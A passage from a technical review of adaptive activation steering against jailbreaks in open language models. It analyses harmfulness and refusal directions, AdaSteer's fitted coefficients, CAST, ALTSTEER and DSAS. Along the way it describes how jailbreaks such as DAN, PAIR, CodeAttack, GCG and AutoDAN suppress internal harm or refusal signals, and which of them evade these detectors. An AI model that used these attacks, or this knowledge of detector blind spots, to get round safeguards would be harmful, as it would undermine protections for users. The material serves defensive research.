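Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can lead to refusal, so Zhao and colleagues needed a task where the two would have different effects. They appended a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. The correct answer for a harmless request is "No", which is also how a refusal might start. Adding the harmfulness direction moved the answers towards "Certainly", as if the request were harmful, while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". This is the best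 evidence that the directions have different functions, because it comes from changing the activations and not only measuring them.

The harm score can also work as a detector, which Zhao and colleagues call Latent Guard. The table gives the percentage of prompts it classified correctly, using only prompts on which the model itself had made a mistake:

| Prompts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
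|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks with an adversarial suffix | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| Jailbreaks by persuasion | 41.6 | 65.0 | 75.0 |
| Jailbreaks with a template | 100.0 | 100.0 | 53.5 |
| Harmless prompts the model refused | 100.0 | 78.5 | 91.6 |
| Harmful prompts the model answered | 93.9 | 59.3 | 54.6 |

The model's own behaviour would score 0% on every row, so the harm score holds information that the refusal decision does not use. The harm score is still wrong on many of the prompts that most need steering. Persuasion is the hardest jailbreak for it in two of the three models, and Zhao and colleagues found that persuasive rewrites sometimes lower the harm signal, while the other jailbreaks mainly lower the refusal signal.

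### How far the separation holds

Zhao and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, extracted the harmfulness and refusal directions from five model families and found that their separation depends on the model and the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions are most alike around layer 12 and move apart in layers 20 to 28. The separation is cleanest in Llama and Gemma and less clean in Mistral and Qwen. The evidence on Qwen is mixed, since they also report a cosine similarity of only 0.05 to 0.17 across most of its layers. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports weak similarity between the two kinds of direction in conversations that build up to a harmful request over several turns, and describes them as partially distinct.

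Refusal can depend on harm even when the two have separate directions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested this in OLMo 3 7B by swapping parts of the activations between 42 pairs of matched requests. Swapping a single harm direction changed refusal about as much as swapping a wider set of moral content, whereas the model's judgements of right and wrong kept changing as the swapped part grew. About three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral content. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal depended on moral content more broadly. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found that refusal in small open models depends more on harm than on alarming wording, though the wording also has an effect.

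Most likely, harm is one of the main inputs to refusal, but other inputs can override it. If so, a refusal score mixes the harm signal with everything else that affects the decision, including the jailbreak.

### Strength by evidence and strength by shortfall

In the toy model from the first section, the model refuses when the refusal projection x reaches 4, and a coefficient of 1 raises x by 5. If p is a probe's probability that the prompt is harmful, the simplest rule based on evidence is

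λ = p

The rule based on shortfall supplies exactly the push that is missing, which is the prompt's flip point:

λ = (4 − x)/5, or 0 if x is already above 4

Here are the strengths for four prompts, with invented values of p:

| Prompt | p | x | Strength by evidence | Strength by shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful, already refused | 0.98 | 5 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Harmful request in a jailbreak | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
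| Harmless request in alarming words | 0.05 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary harmless question | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

Under the evidence rule, the model correctly answers both harmless prompts. But the rule gives the most steering to the plainly harmful prompt, which needs none, and it raises the jailbreak only to 3.5, so the model still answers it. A steeper rule, λ = 1.2p, would make the model refuse the jailbreak, but it would also steer the plainly harmful prompt at 1.18. The shortfall rule makes the model refuse the jailbreak with no excess steering, but it also makes the model refuse both harmless prompts. It steers the ordinary question most because that question is furthest from being refused.

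The two scores measure different things, so a scheme can use p to decide whether to steer and x to decide how much. With the threshold p* = 0.1 from the previous section's loss calculation, the combined rule gives strengths of 0, 0.70, 0 and 0, which is right for all four prompts. Multiplying the two strengths would steer the jailbreak too weakly, at 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42, which raises x only to 2.6.

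A switch that added 0.7 whenever p passed 0.1 would also make all four decisions correctly, but it would push the plainly harmful prompt from 5 to 8.5 for no benefit. In this example, using the refusal score avoids excess steering but changes no decisions.

None of these rules would correct over-refusal. If the harmless request in alarming words had a projection of 4.5, the model would refuse it even without steering. Preventing that refusal would take a coefficient slightly below −0.1, and only a low harm score could justify subtracting the vector. AdaSteer uses both a refusal direction and a harmfulness direction, so it has the information to tell such a request from a harmful one.

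The combined rule also assumes that the harm score stays high under a jailbreak. Chua and colleagues measured three attacks that had succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B. DAN, which asks the model to play an unrestricted persona, left the harm signal high and the refusal signal low, like the jailbreak in the table. PAIR, which uses another model to reword the request, left the harm signal low and the refusal signal high. CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task, left both signals low, close to those of harmless prompts. A rule that uses only these two scores would leave PAIR and CodeAttack prompts unsteered. The PAIR result is also a problem for the shortfall rule, because the model answered those prompts despite their high refusal signal, whereas in the toy model a high projection guarantees a refusal. The pattern was different in Qwen 2.5 7B, where PAIR prompts had moderate to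 high values on both signals.

Some schemes treat a higher refusal score as a reason to steer. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) steers when the activation's cosine similarity with the refusal direction, averaged over all layers, is above zero. The goal is to turn bare refusals into refusals that offer a safe alternative, so the method targets prompts the model is already inclined to refuse. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of replies to harmful BeaverTails prompts that both refused and offered an alternative rose from 34.1% to 62.1%, while the refusal rate stayed about the same (74.9% before, 73.8% after). The same gate would be poorly suited to stopping jailbreaks that work by suppressing the refusal signal.

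For requests that the model already refuses, though, the refusal score can detect harm more reliably. Kwon and colleagues built their refusal gate and Latent Guard from the same small sets of harmful and harmless prompts, fitted CAST by its usual grid search, and tested all three on other data. CAST flagged many maths problems as harmful and Latent Guard missed many harmful requests, while the refusal gate separated harmful from harmless prompts more consistently. Llama 3.1 8B refused about 93% of the harmful test requests without any steering, so the test provides little evidence about harmful prompts that the model answers or harmless ones that it refuses.

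### Which token and layer to read

The last instruction token is the natural place to read harm. In multi-turn attacks, *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* found that directions taken from instruction tokens separated prompts better than those from template tokens in most settings. But the last instruction token can be a question mark, a full stop or a word, and the activation there depends heavily on which it is. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the identity of this token explained the harm scores in 71 of 75 training runs. A probe trained on harmful commands and harmless questions might therefore learn to detect punctuation. One remedy is to subtract the average score of prompts that end in the same token. With this correction, models trained by the same recipe agreed on harm scores about as well as on refusal scores,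 with a correlation of 0.74.

The last template token is the same for every prompt, which removes this problem, but its activations carry less detail about the request. Reblitz-Richardson found that activations at this position varied over an effective 8.6 to 14.7 dimensions in four models, compared with more than 33 at positions inside the text in the three models where both were reported. This position suits a refusal score better than a harm score.

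The choice of layer matters most when a scheme uses both scores. Around layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, where the two directions nearly coincide, a harm score and a refusal score would largely duplicate each other. Chua and colleagues rate each layer by how far apart the harmfulness and refusal directions are, both in the prompt and in the reply, and by how well each direction in the prompt matches its counterpart in the reply. They select layers 25 to 28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 21 to 24 in Qwen 2.5 7B this way for fine-tuning, and nobody has shown that these layers also give the best score for setting a steering strength.

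Reading one layer can go badly wrong. Kwon and colleagues compared three versions of their refusal gate, all with the threshold at zero:

| Model and layers read | Harmful prompts steered | Steered prompts that were harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all layers averaged | 76.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, last layer | 88.8% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, steering layer | 90.4% | 74.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, all layers averaged | 80.6% | 98.9% |
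| Qwen 2.5 7B, last layer | 85.4% | 96.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, steering layer | 100.0% | 39.4% |

In Qwen, the gate at the steering layer opened for essentially every prompt. A fitted threshold might have fixed this, since the activations at that layer may all lean towards the refusal direction. Averaging over layers gave the fewest false alarms but missed more harmful prompts than the alternatives. Kwon and colleagues chose averaging because most real traffic is harmless.

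Reading the score from a late layer also delays the steering. If the score comes from layer 27 and the steering vector is added at layer 13, the prompt has already passed layer 13 by the time the strength is known. The software must then either process the prompt again or leave the first token of the reply unsteered, and that token often determines whether the reply is a refusal.

Scoring the reply as well as the prompt could catch attacks that hide the harm at first. When Chua and colleagues averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of the reply, the harm signal was strong again for both DAN and PAIR, and moderate for CodeAttack. But by then the model has already written some of the harmful text, and a gate that reads the reply can keep triggering itself.

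### Does a direction that detects well also steer well?

The best direction for detection takes into account how much prompts of the same kind vary, which the best direction for steering need not do. In the toy model, the harmful and harmless averages differ by (3, 4). If the first number has a variance of 1 within each group and the second a variance of 4, the standard formula for the best linear detector divides each difference by its variance, giving (3/1, 4/4) = (3, 1). The averages are 3.6 standard deviations apart along this direction, compared with 2.9 along (3, 4). But adding (3, 1) to the harmless average (1, 0) gives (4, 1), while adding (3, 4) gives the harmful average, (4, 4).

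Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes in three models, choosing strengths so that every direction disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the best steering direction was closer to the difference of averages than the best detector was. They did not test refusal.

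The rule has exceptions. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared difference-in-means with logistic regression, a common way to train a linear probe, in Llama 3.1 8B. For deception and for recognising high-stakes situations, logistic regression was better at detection and difference-in-means was better at steering. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, the result was reversed. They also found that the best layer for steering can come well before the best layer for detection.

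For refusal, experiments by Zhao and colleagues also suggest separate directions. The harmfulness direction identified harmful requests in all three models, but in Qwen 2 and Llama 2 it caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did. It also varied more with the type of harm. In Qwen 2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. So one refusal vector can probably serve many kinds of harm, while the harm probe needs training examples from each.

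A refusal vector that doesn't also capture harmfulness is harder to build. Kwon and colleagues subtract the average activation on harmful prompts that the model answered from the average on harmful prompts that it refused, which largely cancels the harmfulness common to both groups. This method needs enough harmful prompts that the model answers. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) could not build such a vector from ordinary conversations for most of its models, because six of the eight refused almost every harmful request.

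## How does AdaSteer turn two projections into a steering strength?

AdaSteer uses both scores compared in the previous section, which measure how far a prompt's activation lies along a refusal direction and along a harmfulness direction. It converts each score into a coefficient with a linear formula and clips the coefficient between two bounds. It then adds two steering vectors, each scaled by its coefficient. The *AdaSteer* team, led from the Harbin Institute of Technology, presented the method at the EMNLP conference in November 2025 with fitted settings for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. These settings can be used to calculate how much the strength varies from prompt to prompt, which differs between the three models.

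### Two directions with one origin

The method needs three groups of prompts: harmful ones that the model refused, harmful ones that it answered, and harmless ones that it answered. The harmful prompts are plain requests from four public sets, including AdvBench, with no jailbreak around them. The harmless ones come from OR-Bench, so they sound alarming. The team records the activation at each prompt's last token and averages it within each group. Writing μ for a group's average, the two directions are

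d_RD = μ(refused harmful) − μ(answered harmful)

d_HD = μ(answered harmless) − μ(answered harmful)

Like Kwon and colleagues' refusal vector, d_RD compares only harmful prompts, while d_HD compares only prompts the model answered. d_HD points from harmful towards harmless, so a larger projection onto it means a safer prompt.

Positions along both directions start from the same origin, the average of the answered harmful prompts:

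pos_RD = (h − μ(answered harmful)) · d_RD

pos_HD = (h − μ(answered harmful)) · d_HD

Each position is a dot product with the whole difference vector d, not a unit vector, so it equals the distance along d multiplied by the length of d. In the toy model, the refusal vector (3, 4) has length 5, so a prompt 2 units along that direction would have a position of 10. Positions therefore have no common scale across models or layers, and a slope fitted on one model can't be reused on another.

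AdaSteer reads each position at a single layer. The refusal layer is 8 in Llama, 5 in Qwen and 12 in Gemma, and the harmfulness layer is 13, 13 and 19, respectively. The harmfulness layer is the one where harmless and harmful prompts overlap least. The team says it chose a refusal layer where harmless prompts have lower positions than harmful ones, to limit the effect on harmless prompts. That seems backwards, because lower positions get stronger steering. In the team's averages for Llama and Gemma, harmless prompts have higher positions than nearly all the jailbreaks.

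AdaSteer also takes both projections from the same token, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness shows most clearly at the end of the user's text and refusal at the end of the chat template.

### Two laws, two straight lines

The team sums up what it saw in plots of these positions as two laws. The Rejection Law holds that a prompt further against the refusal direction needs a larger coefficient before the model refuses it. The Harmfulness Law holds that a prompt further towards the harmless side needs a larger push towards being answered. As formulas, they are

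λ_r = w_r · pos_RD + b_r

λ_c = w_c · pos_HD + b_c

and the steered activation is

h′ = h + λ_r · v_RD + λ_c · v_HD

The team uses d_RD itself as v_RD, without the search over candidate vectors that Arditi and colleagues ran. v_HD is a compliance vector, meant to push the model towards answering. AdaSteer adds both vectors at every layer and every token, using each layer's own version of them. The harmfulness reading comes from layer 13 or later, so steering the early layers requires the extra pass mentioned in the previous section.

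The Rejection Law is the shortfall rule from the previous section with its slope and offset fitted to data. If a model refuses once the position reaches a threshold T, and a coefficient of λ at one layer raises the position by λ|d|², then the flip point is

λ = (T − pos) / |d|²

This formula is linear in the position, with slope −1/|d|². Steering at every layer makes it inexact, because the pushes accumulate, but a straight line could still serve as an approximation.

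The evidence for the Rejection Law is weaker than its name suggests. The team reports an almost linear relationship between each jailbreak type's position along the direction and the strength needed to make the model refuse it. According to the appendix, though, the team first located the average position of the refused harmful prompts to find that strength. If they then computed the strength as the distance to that point, the relationship would be linear by construction.

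The team also states the law in another form, that jailbreaks further against the refusal direction are harder for the unsteered model to resist. The published averages allow a rough check, which ranks the seven jailbreaks by position and by how often the unsteered model refused them. The rank correlation is 0.64 in Llama, 0.21 in Qwen and −0.54 in Gemma, where 1 would mean perfect agreement with the law. In Gemma, prompts with an optimised suffix (the GCG attack) had the lowest average position, but the model refused 90% of them, more than for any other attack. The check is rough because it has only seven points, and the positions are averages over only the prompts that the model answered.

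The team calls both fits "logistic regression", but the formulas never convert their result into a probability, and λ_c can fall to −0.5 in Llama. Canesse and colleagues, who rebuilt the method for their tests, call the formulas affine (a straight line with an offset).

A true logistic regression could still produce the same kind of line. If the log-odds of refusal were aλ + c·pos + e, the chance of refusal would be 50% at λ = −(c·pos + e)/a, which is linear in the position. That regression would use the outcome at every strength tried, whereas the team describes recording only the strength at which each prompt's reply changed and fitting the line to those.

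### Fitting the lines to flip points

To fit λ_r, AdaSteer takes harmful prompts that the model answers, steers each one at various strengths, and records the strength that induces refusal along with the prompt's original position. Decoding is greedy, so each prompt has a definite point on the grid of tested strengths where the model starts refusing. AdaSteer fits a line to these pairs of position and strength, then adjusts the slope and offset with a grid search on validation data.

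The team fits the λ_c line afterwards, with the refusal steering already on. They take harmless prompts that the model now wrongly refuses, raise λ_c until the model answers, and fit that threshold against pos_HD. They then run another small grid search.

The team fitted the lines to only 15 answered harmful prompts for Llama, 13 for Qwen and 5 for Gemma, with equal numbers of refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones. It was surprised that so few were enough. The validation data consists of the remaining OR-Bench prompts and four popular jailbreak templates, Dev Mode V2, Dev Mode + Ranti, BetterDAN and Evil Confidant. So the initial fit uses plain harmful requests, and jailbreaks are used only in the grid search.

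Five invented prompts illustrate the line's guarantee and its limits. Their positions average zero, as they must if the same answered prompts also define the origin.

| Position | Flip point | Strength from the line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.06 | refused |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.115 | still answered |
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.17 | refused |
| −5 | 0.20 | 0.225 | refused |
| −10 | 0.30 | 0.28 | still answered |

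The least-squares line is λ_r = 0.17 − 0.011 · pos. It passes through the middle of the points, so some prompts get less steering than they need to reach their flip points, and the model still answers two of the five harmful prompts. Too little steering is the worse error here, so the line should run along the top of the points. Raising it by 0.035 would be enough to make the model refuse all five. A grid search scored on refusals would tend to raise the line too.

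Extrapolation is a bigger problem. At a position of −70, the same line gives 0.94. If the last prompt had flipped at 0.20 instead of 0.30, the line would be 0.15 − 0.007 · pos and would give 0.64 at −70, so changing one prompt lowers the result by about a third. This matters for AdaSteer because the jailbreaks lie far from the plain harmful prompts that set the origin. In Llama, the jailbreaks' average positions range from −26 to −75.

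AdaSteer clips each coefficient to a lower and an upper bound because, past a certain point, a larger value has no further effect on the decision and can degrade the generated text.

Canesse and colleagues give a recipe that makes the procedure easier to repeat:

1. Compute d_RD from harmful prompts that the model answered and refused (they used 300 and 1,200), and d_HD from answered harmful prompts and harmless prompts from Alpaca and CoCoNot, another public set.
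2. Run the validation prompts with the refusal vector alone, over a grid of λ_r values. Label each prompt with the smallest value that makes the model refuse, and fit w_r and b_r to the labels.
3. Run them again with both vectors, over a grid of λ_c values. Label each wrongly refused prompt with the smallest value that brings back the original answer, and fit w_c and b_c.
4. Set bounds for both coefficients, then compute both afresh for every new prompt.

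The recipe doesn't specify how to handle prompts that no strength on the grid flips. Leaving them out would bias the line towards prompts that are easy to flip. Canesse and colleagues apply the refusal vector from the middle layers and the compliance vector in the last quarter of the model, whereas the original method steers all layers.

Canesse and colleagues' fitted values differ greatly from the original ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, *AdaSteer* reports w_r = −0.02 and b_r = −1.2, while they report w_r = −0.00063 and b_r = 106.3. With their values, the coefficient reaches zero only at a position of about 169,000. Positions may be on a much larger scale in their implementation, since difference vectors vary in length from layer to layer. If they aren't, the coefficient hardly changes between prompts, and a bound would determine it nearly every time. For Mistral 7B, both signs are reversed (0.0011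 and −75.6), which gives the same rule only if the vector points the other way. The method is reproducible, but the fitted values can't be copied from one implementation to another.

### The Llama 3.1 coefficients

In Llama the refusal coefficient is

λ_r = −0.02 · pos_RD − 1.2, clipped between 0.08 and 0.22

λ_r is 0.08 at positions of −64 and above, and 0.22 at −71 and below. Between these positions, it rises by 0.02 for each unit the position falls. The table gives the team's average positions and coefficients for seven jailbreaks and three sets of harmless prompts, counting only prompts that the unsteered model answered.

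| Prompts | pos_RD | λ_r | pos_HD | λ_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN (jailbreaks evolved by a genetic algorithm) | −74.8 | 0.22 | −17.4 | 0.03 |
| Cipher (encoded requests) | −72.2 | 0.20 | −12.8 | 0.10 |
| AIM (an amoral persona) | −71.8 | 0.21 | −17.5 | 0.02 |
| Multilingual (languages with little training data) | −68.9 | 0.17 | −14.7 | 0.07 |
| ReNeLLM (requests nested in tasks such as code) | −65.1 | 0.13 | −25.6 | −0.11 |
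| Jailbroken (Base64 and similar tricks) | −63.8 | 0.14 | −15.4 | 0.05 |
| AlpacaEval (ordinary, harmless) | −51.0 | 0.09 | 6.0 | 0.22 |
| OKTest (harmless, alarming) | −45.6 | 0.08 | 15.0 | 0.30 |
| XSTest (harmless, alarming) | −40.7 | 0.08 | 18.4 | 0.32 |
| GCG (an optimised suffix) | −26.4 | 0.08 | −17.0 | 0.01 |

The averages span about 48 units, and the line slopes over only 7 of them. Only Multilingual and ReNeLLM have averages in the sloping part, with Jailbroken just outside. The average coefficient equals a bound on AutoDAN, GCG, XSTest and OKTest, so nearly every prompt within each of these sets got the same λ_r.

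For the other sets, the averages don't show whether the response is graded or a mixture of two levels. Jailbroken's average of 0.14 could come from 43% of its prompts being at 0.22 and the rest at 0.08, or from many of them lying on the slope. A switch at −67.5 with those two levels would match AdaSteer's λ_r outside the 7-unit band and differ from it by at most 0.07 inside. So for Llama, the refusal coefficient is close to a two-level switch with a short ramp in the middle.

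The ramp still removes the abrupt jump of CAST's gate, since two prompts 0.1 apart in position get values of λ_r that differ by at most 0.002. Each reply can still flip abruptly, but different prompts on the ramp will flip at different positions. CAST's low level is zero, whereas AdaSteer gives the harmless prompts refusal steering of 0.08 at every layer, which only the compliance vector can undo.

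The printed line can't be the direct result of the flip-point fit. A least-squares line passes through the average of its data, so if the origin is the average position of the fitted prompts, b_r must equal their average flip point. That average must be positive, because the model answers these prompts until something pushes it to refuse. But Llama's b_r is −1.2. A typical plain harmful request that the model answers would sit at the origin, where the line would subtract the refusal vector and clipping raises the strength to 0.08, the lowest the method allows. Qwen's b_r of 1.4 is positive but seven times the largest λ_r the method allows for Qwen. Either the team measured positions differently from its formulas, or the grid search moved the line to where the validation jailbreaks lie. In the second case, the flip points gave a starting guess, and the final line depends mostly on the four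 jailbreak templates.

The compliance coefficient is more graded. With w_c = 0.017, b_c = 0.25, and bounds of −0.5 and 0.25, it varies for positions between −44 and 0. All seven jailbreak averages lie in that range, while the three harmless averages lie above it.

Some of the printed values conflict. The average λ_r for AIM is printed as −0.21, which is below the lower bound. The line gives about 0.22 there, so the minus sign is almost certainly a misprint, and the table above corrects it. The average λ_c values for XSTest and OKTest, 0.32 and 0.30, exceed the stated upper bound of 0.25. The λ_c line also gives values about 0.05 to 0.08 below the printed average on every jailbreak. Changing b_c from 0.25 to 0.32 brings the line to within about 0.02 of all seven jailbreak averages, so the averages probably come from a slightly different setting than the printed one.

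### Two sensors, one axis

The compliance vector comes from projecting the harmfulness direction onto the refusal direction:

v_HD = d_RD · d_RDᵀ · d_HD

The last two factors, d_RDᵀ · d_HD, are a dot product, which is a single number. Calling it s gives

v_HD = s · d_RD

So the compliance vector is the refusal vector multiplied by a number. Substituting this into the steering formula gives

h′ = h + (λ_r + s · λ_c) · d_RD

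AdaSteer measures projections onto two directions but steers along only one. The number s differs by layer, and it should be negative so that a positive λ_c counteracts refusal. If adding v_HD with a positive coefficient doesn't make the model more compliant, the team reverses the vector.

If the toy model's refusal direction is (3, 4) and its harmfulness direction is (−2, 1), then s = 3 × (−2) + 4 × 1 = −2 and v_HD = (−6, −8). One unit of λ_c therefore cancels two units of λ_r. The harmfulness direction is mostly perpendicular to the refusal direction. Its component along the refusal axis has length 0.4, and its perpendicular component has length 2.2. Both components contribute to pos_HD, but the steering discards the perpendicular one.

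(The standard formula for a projection would also divide by |d_RD|², which is 25 here, giving a vector 25 times shorter. The result lies on the refusal axis either way. The team has published its code, which would show which scaling it used.)

When neither coefficient is at a bound, the net strength λ_r + s · λ_c is a weighted sum of two linear readings plus a constant, which is the same form as a single linear probe on the activations of both layers. Because AdaSteer adds the two readings, a high score on one can offset a low score on the other. The earlier rule instead needs a condition, because it uses harm to determine whether to steer and the refusal shortfall to determine how much.

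For Llama, the offset mostly works as intended. If s were −1 at every layer, the net strength would be λ_r − λ_c, and the averages above would give 0.07 to 0.24 on the seven jailbreaks and −0.13 to −0.24 on the three harmless sets. Most of the gap between the two groups comes from the harmfulness reading. For example, GCG and XSTest prompts get the same λ_r of 0.08, so only λ_c separates them. The negative net values mean that steering moves harmless prompts away from refusal, which an on-off gate with a refusal vector cannot do.

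### Removing or reversing each vector

The team tested what each vector contributes by removing the refusal vector, removing the compliance vector, or replacing the compliance vector with the reversed refusal vector, −v_RD. Each cell gives three percentages: jailbreak prompts refused, harmless prompts from XSTest and OKTest answered, and the win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares the steered model's replies with the unsteered model's. A win rate of 50 means no loss of quality.

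| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 38.1 / 94.4 / 50.0 | 41.4 / 95.0 / 50.0 | 30.3 / 86.3 / 50.0 |
| Full AdaSteer | 91.9 / 97.8 / 50.0 | 91.7 / 91.1 / 48.4 | 85.9 / 92.8 / 48.3 |
| No refusal vector | 39.6 / 98.6 / 50.7 | 46.0 / 96.6 / 48.8 | 56.6 / 88.7 / 50.0 |
| No compliance vector | 91.6 / 74.4 / 45.7 | 92.9 / 79.6 / 36.4 | 92.1 / 90.2 / 33.1 |
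| −v_RD in place of the compliance vector | 92.1 / 95.2 / 47.0 | 87.4 / 90.6 / 48.1 | 91.4 / 96.6 / 46.0 |

Without the compliance vector, Llama still refuses the jailbreaks, but it also refuses about a quarter of the harmless prompts that sound alarming. In Gemma, removing the vector mostly hurts ordinary requests, where the win rate drops to 33.1. The shortfall rule in the previous section has the same weakness.

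The team concludes from the last row that reversing the refusal vector is a poor substitute and that a defence needs steering along both directions. But v_HD is already a multiple of the refusal vector, so the comparison only tests different amounts of steering along the same axis, scaled by s at each layer in the full method and by −1 in the substitute. The substitute did somewhat worse on harmless prompts in Llama and on jailbreaks in Qwen. In Gemma it did better on both refusal measures but had a slightly lower win rate.

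The compliance vector can steer in both directions, because a negative λ_c pushes the model toward refusal. In Qwen, the average λ_c is 0.31 on AIM, −0.52 on Cipher and −0.48 on ReNeLLM. With only the compliance vector active, Qwen's refusal rate fell from 92% to 25% on AIM, but rose from 0% to 23% on Cipher and from 3% to 51% on ReNeLLM.

Gemma's results show a risk in applying the shortfall line to prompts that the model already refuses. In Gemma, λ_r is allowed to go negative, and it does so for positions above 35. Gemma refused 90% of GCG prompts without steering, but only 60% with just the refusal vector active. The likely reason is that prompts the model was already refusing lay far enough along the refusal direction to get a negative coefficient, which turned some refusals into answers. The full method refused 86%, because λ_c is negative on these prompts and restores most of the push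 toward refusal. A floor of zero on λ_r, which Qwen has, would avoid the problem. Llama's floor is 0.08.

None of these tests holds a coefficient fixed or replaces the line with its two bounds. They show that AdaSteer needs a push towards refusal and a harm reading to counteract it, but not whether the grading itself helps. AdaSteer beat CAST on average, both in the team's own tests and in those of Canesse and colleagues, but the two methods differ in their vectors and scores as well as their grading.

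### Qwen and Gemma

The same arithmetic for the other two models gives the range of positions over which each coefficient varies, with the number of the ten dataset averages that fall inside it:

| Coefficient | Varies between positions | Dataset averages | Averages inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama λ_r | −71 and −64 | −75 to −26 | 2 of 10 |
| Llama λ_c | −44 and 0 | −26 to 18 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen λ_r | 120 and 140 | 114 to 133 | 9 of 10 |
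| Qwen λ_c | 38 and 55 | 37 to 55 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma λ_r | −15 and 85 | 22 to 54 | 10 of 10 |
| Gemma λ_c | 44 and 52 | 30 to 79 | 2 of 10 |

Qwen has the most clearly graded strengths of the three models, but they hardly distinguish jailbreaks from harmless prompts. The average λ_r is 0.16 on both Jailbroken and OKTest. Qwen's printed bounds for λ_r are swapped, with 0 as the upper bound and 0.2 as the lower, and the published averages make sense only if they are exchanged.

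The harmfulness reading doesn't help much either. The team acknowledges that Qwen doesn't clearly separate harmful from harmless prompts along this direction, and the average positions suggest that the direction partly works in reverse. Harmless sets average between 36.8 and 42.6 and jailbreaks between 39.9 and 54.9, so the jailbreaks mostly lie further to the supposedly harmless side. The fitted slope w_c is −0.06, opposite in sign to the Harmfulness Law. The AIM attack gets almost the same λ_c as XSTest, 0.31 against 0.30.

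AdaSteer nevertheless works in Qwen, which the team credits to further tuning on the validation set. Another explanation is that steering makes the model refuse harmful prompts more easily than harmless ones. Multilingual attacks and OKTest questions get nearly the same average coefficients (0.17 and 0.09 for the attacks, 0.16 and 0.12 for the questions). Yet the refusal rate on the attacks rose from 14% to 90%, while Qwen still answered most of the OKTest questions (95.2% in one table and 87.0% in another, which swaps the XSTest and OKTest figures). A fixed strength near these values could therefore have produced much of the effect. This is only suggestive, because averages can hide differences between individual prompts.

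Gemma's λ_c is close to an on-off switch and takes roughly two values, its bounds of −0.06 and 0.02. Of the three models, Gemma has the cleanest separation along the harmfulness direction, and λ_c varies only for projections between 44 and 52. Five of the jailbreak averages fall below that range, and all three harmless averages fall above it, at 65 to 79.

Gemma's λ_r appears fully graded in the table, but this depends on bounds that may be misprinted. The printed bounds are ±0.2, but the published averages lie between −0.020 and 0.020. With bounds of ±0.02, the coefficient would vary only between positions 30 and 40, and three of the ten averages would fall inside that range. Other entries for Gemma look like copying errors. AutoDAN has the same position, 30.39, along both directions, and for AutoDAN, Cipher, XSTest and OKTest the printed λ_c is exactly the negative of λ_r. Anyone reimplementing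 the method on Gemma should refit the lines and choose the bounds again.

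## How can a probability, a margin or a projection serve as the coefficient directly?

AdaSteer fits its lines by steering each sample prompt at a range of strengths and recording where the reply flips. Several other methods skip that step. They train a probe or compute a direction from labelled examples, then convert the resulting probability, margin (distance from the probe's decision boundary) or projection into a coefficient, using a formula with only one or two settings to tune.

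Only one of the six methods described here targets harmful requests, and it works on models that take images as well as text. The others target toxic language, untruthful answers, wrong answers, general concepts such as sarcasm, and questions that the evidence can't settle. Using one of their formulas for refusal requires a new score and a new vector, and some of the formulas give badly wrong steering strengths when the score and vector don't match.

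### A probability as the coefficient

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS), by a team at Apple and the Autonomous University of Barcelona, multiplies the steering by a probability. At each steered layer, a logistic probe reads the activation h and outputs g(h), a number between 0 and 1. The new activation is a weighted average of the original and the fully steered one:

h′ = (1 − g(h)) · h + g(h) · T(h)

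T stands for any steering method. With plain vector addition, T(h) = h + λv, and the formula simplifies to

h′ = h + g(h) · λ · v

The steering coefficient is the probe's probability times a maximum strength λ. The longer form also covers methods that rescale the activation instead of adding a vector.

The method needs three sets of examples. The source set shows the unwanted behaviour, the target set shows the wanted behaviour, and the control set contains neutral text that steering should leave alone. The source and target sets determine the steering, while the source and control sets train the probe. For toxicity, the team used 32 toxic sentences as the source and 32 non-toxic ones for each of the other sets. They advise keeping the control set separate from the target set when the target is narrow, such as a list of refusal phrases. For refusal, the source set would contain harmful requests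 and the control set a broad range of harmless ones.

With 64 training sentences and far more numbers than that in each activation, a linear classifier can separate the two groups perfectly by chance. The team therefore uses principal component analysis to reduce each activation to its five main directions of variation before fitting the probe. It then combines the reduction with the probe's weights, so running the probe takes one dot product per token at each layer. If the probe learns nothing at a layer, it outputs about 0.5 for everything, which steers every token at half strength. An optional accuracy threshold turns off steering at such layers.

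Because the training sentences have no labels for which tokens are toxic, the team trains the probe on each sentence's average activation, then applies it to every token separately. On 2,000 posts in which people had marked the toxic words, the probe ranked toxic tokens above other tokens in the same posts about 70% to 76% of the time, where chance is 50%. Toxicity is often in particular words, but the harm in a request usually depends on the whole sentence, so a per-token harm probe might steer hardest at the alarming word in a harmless question.

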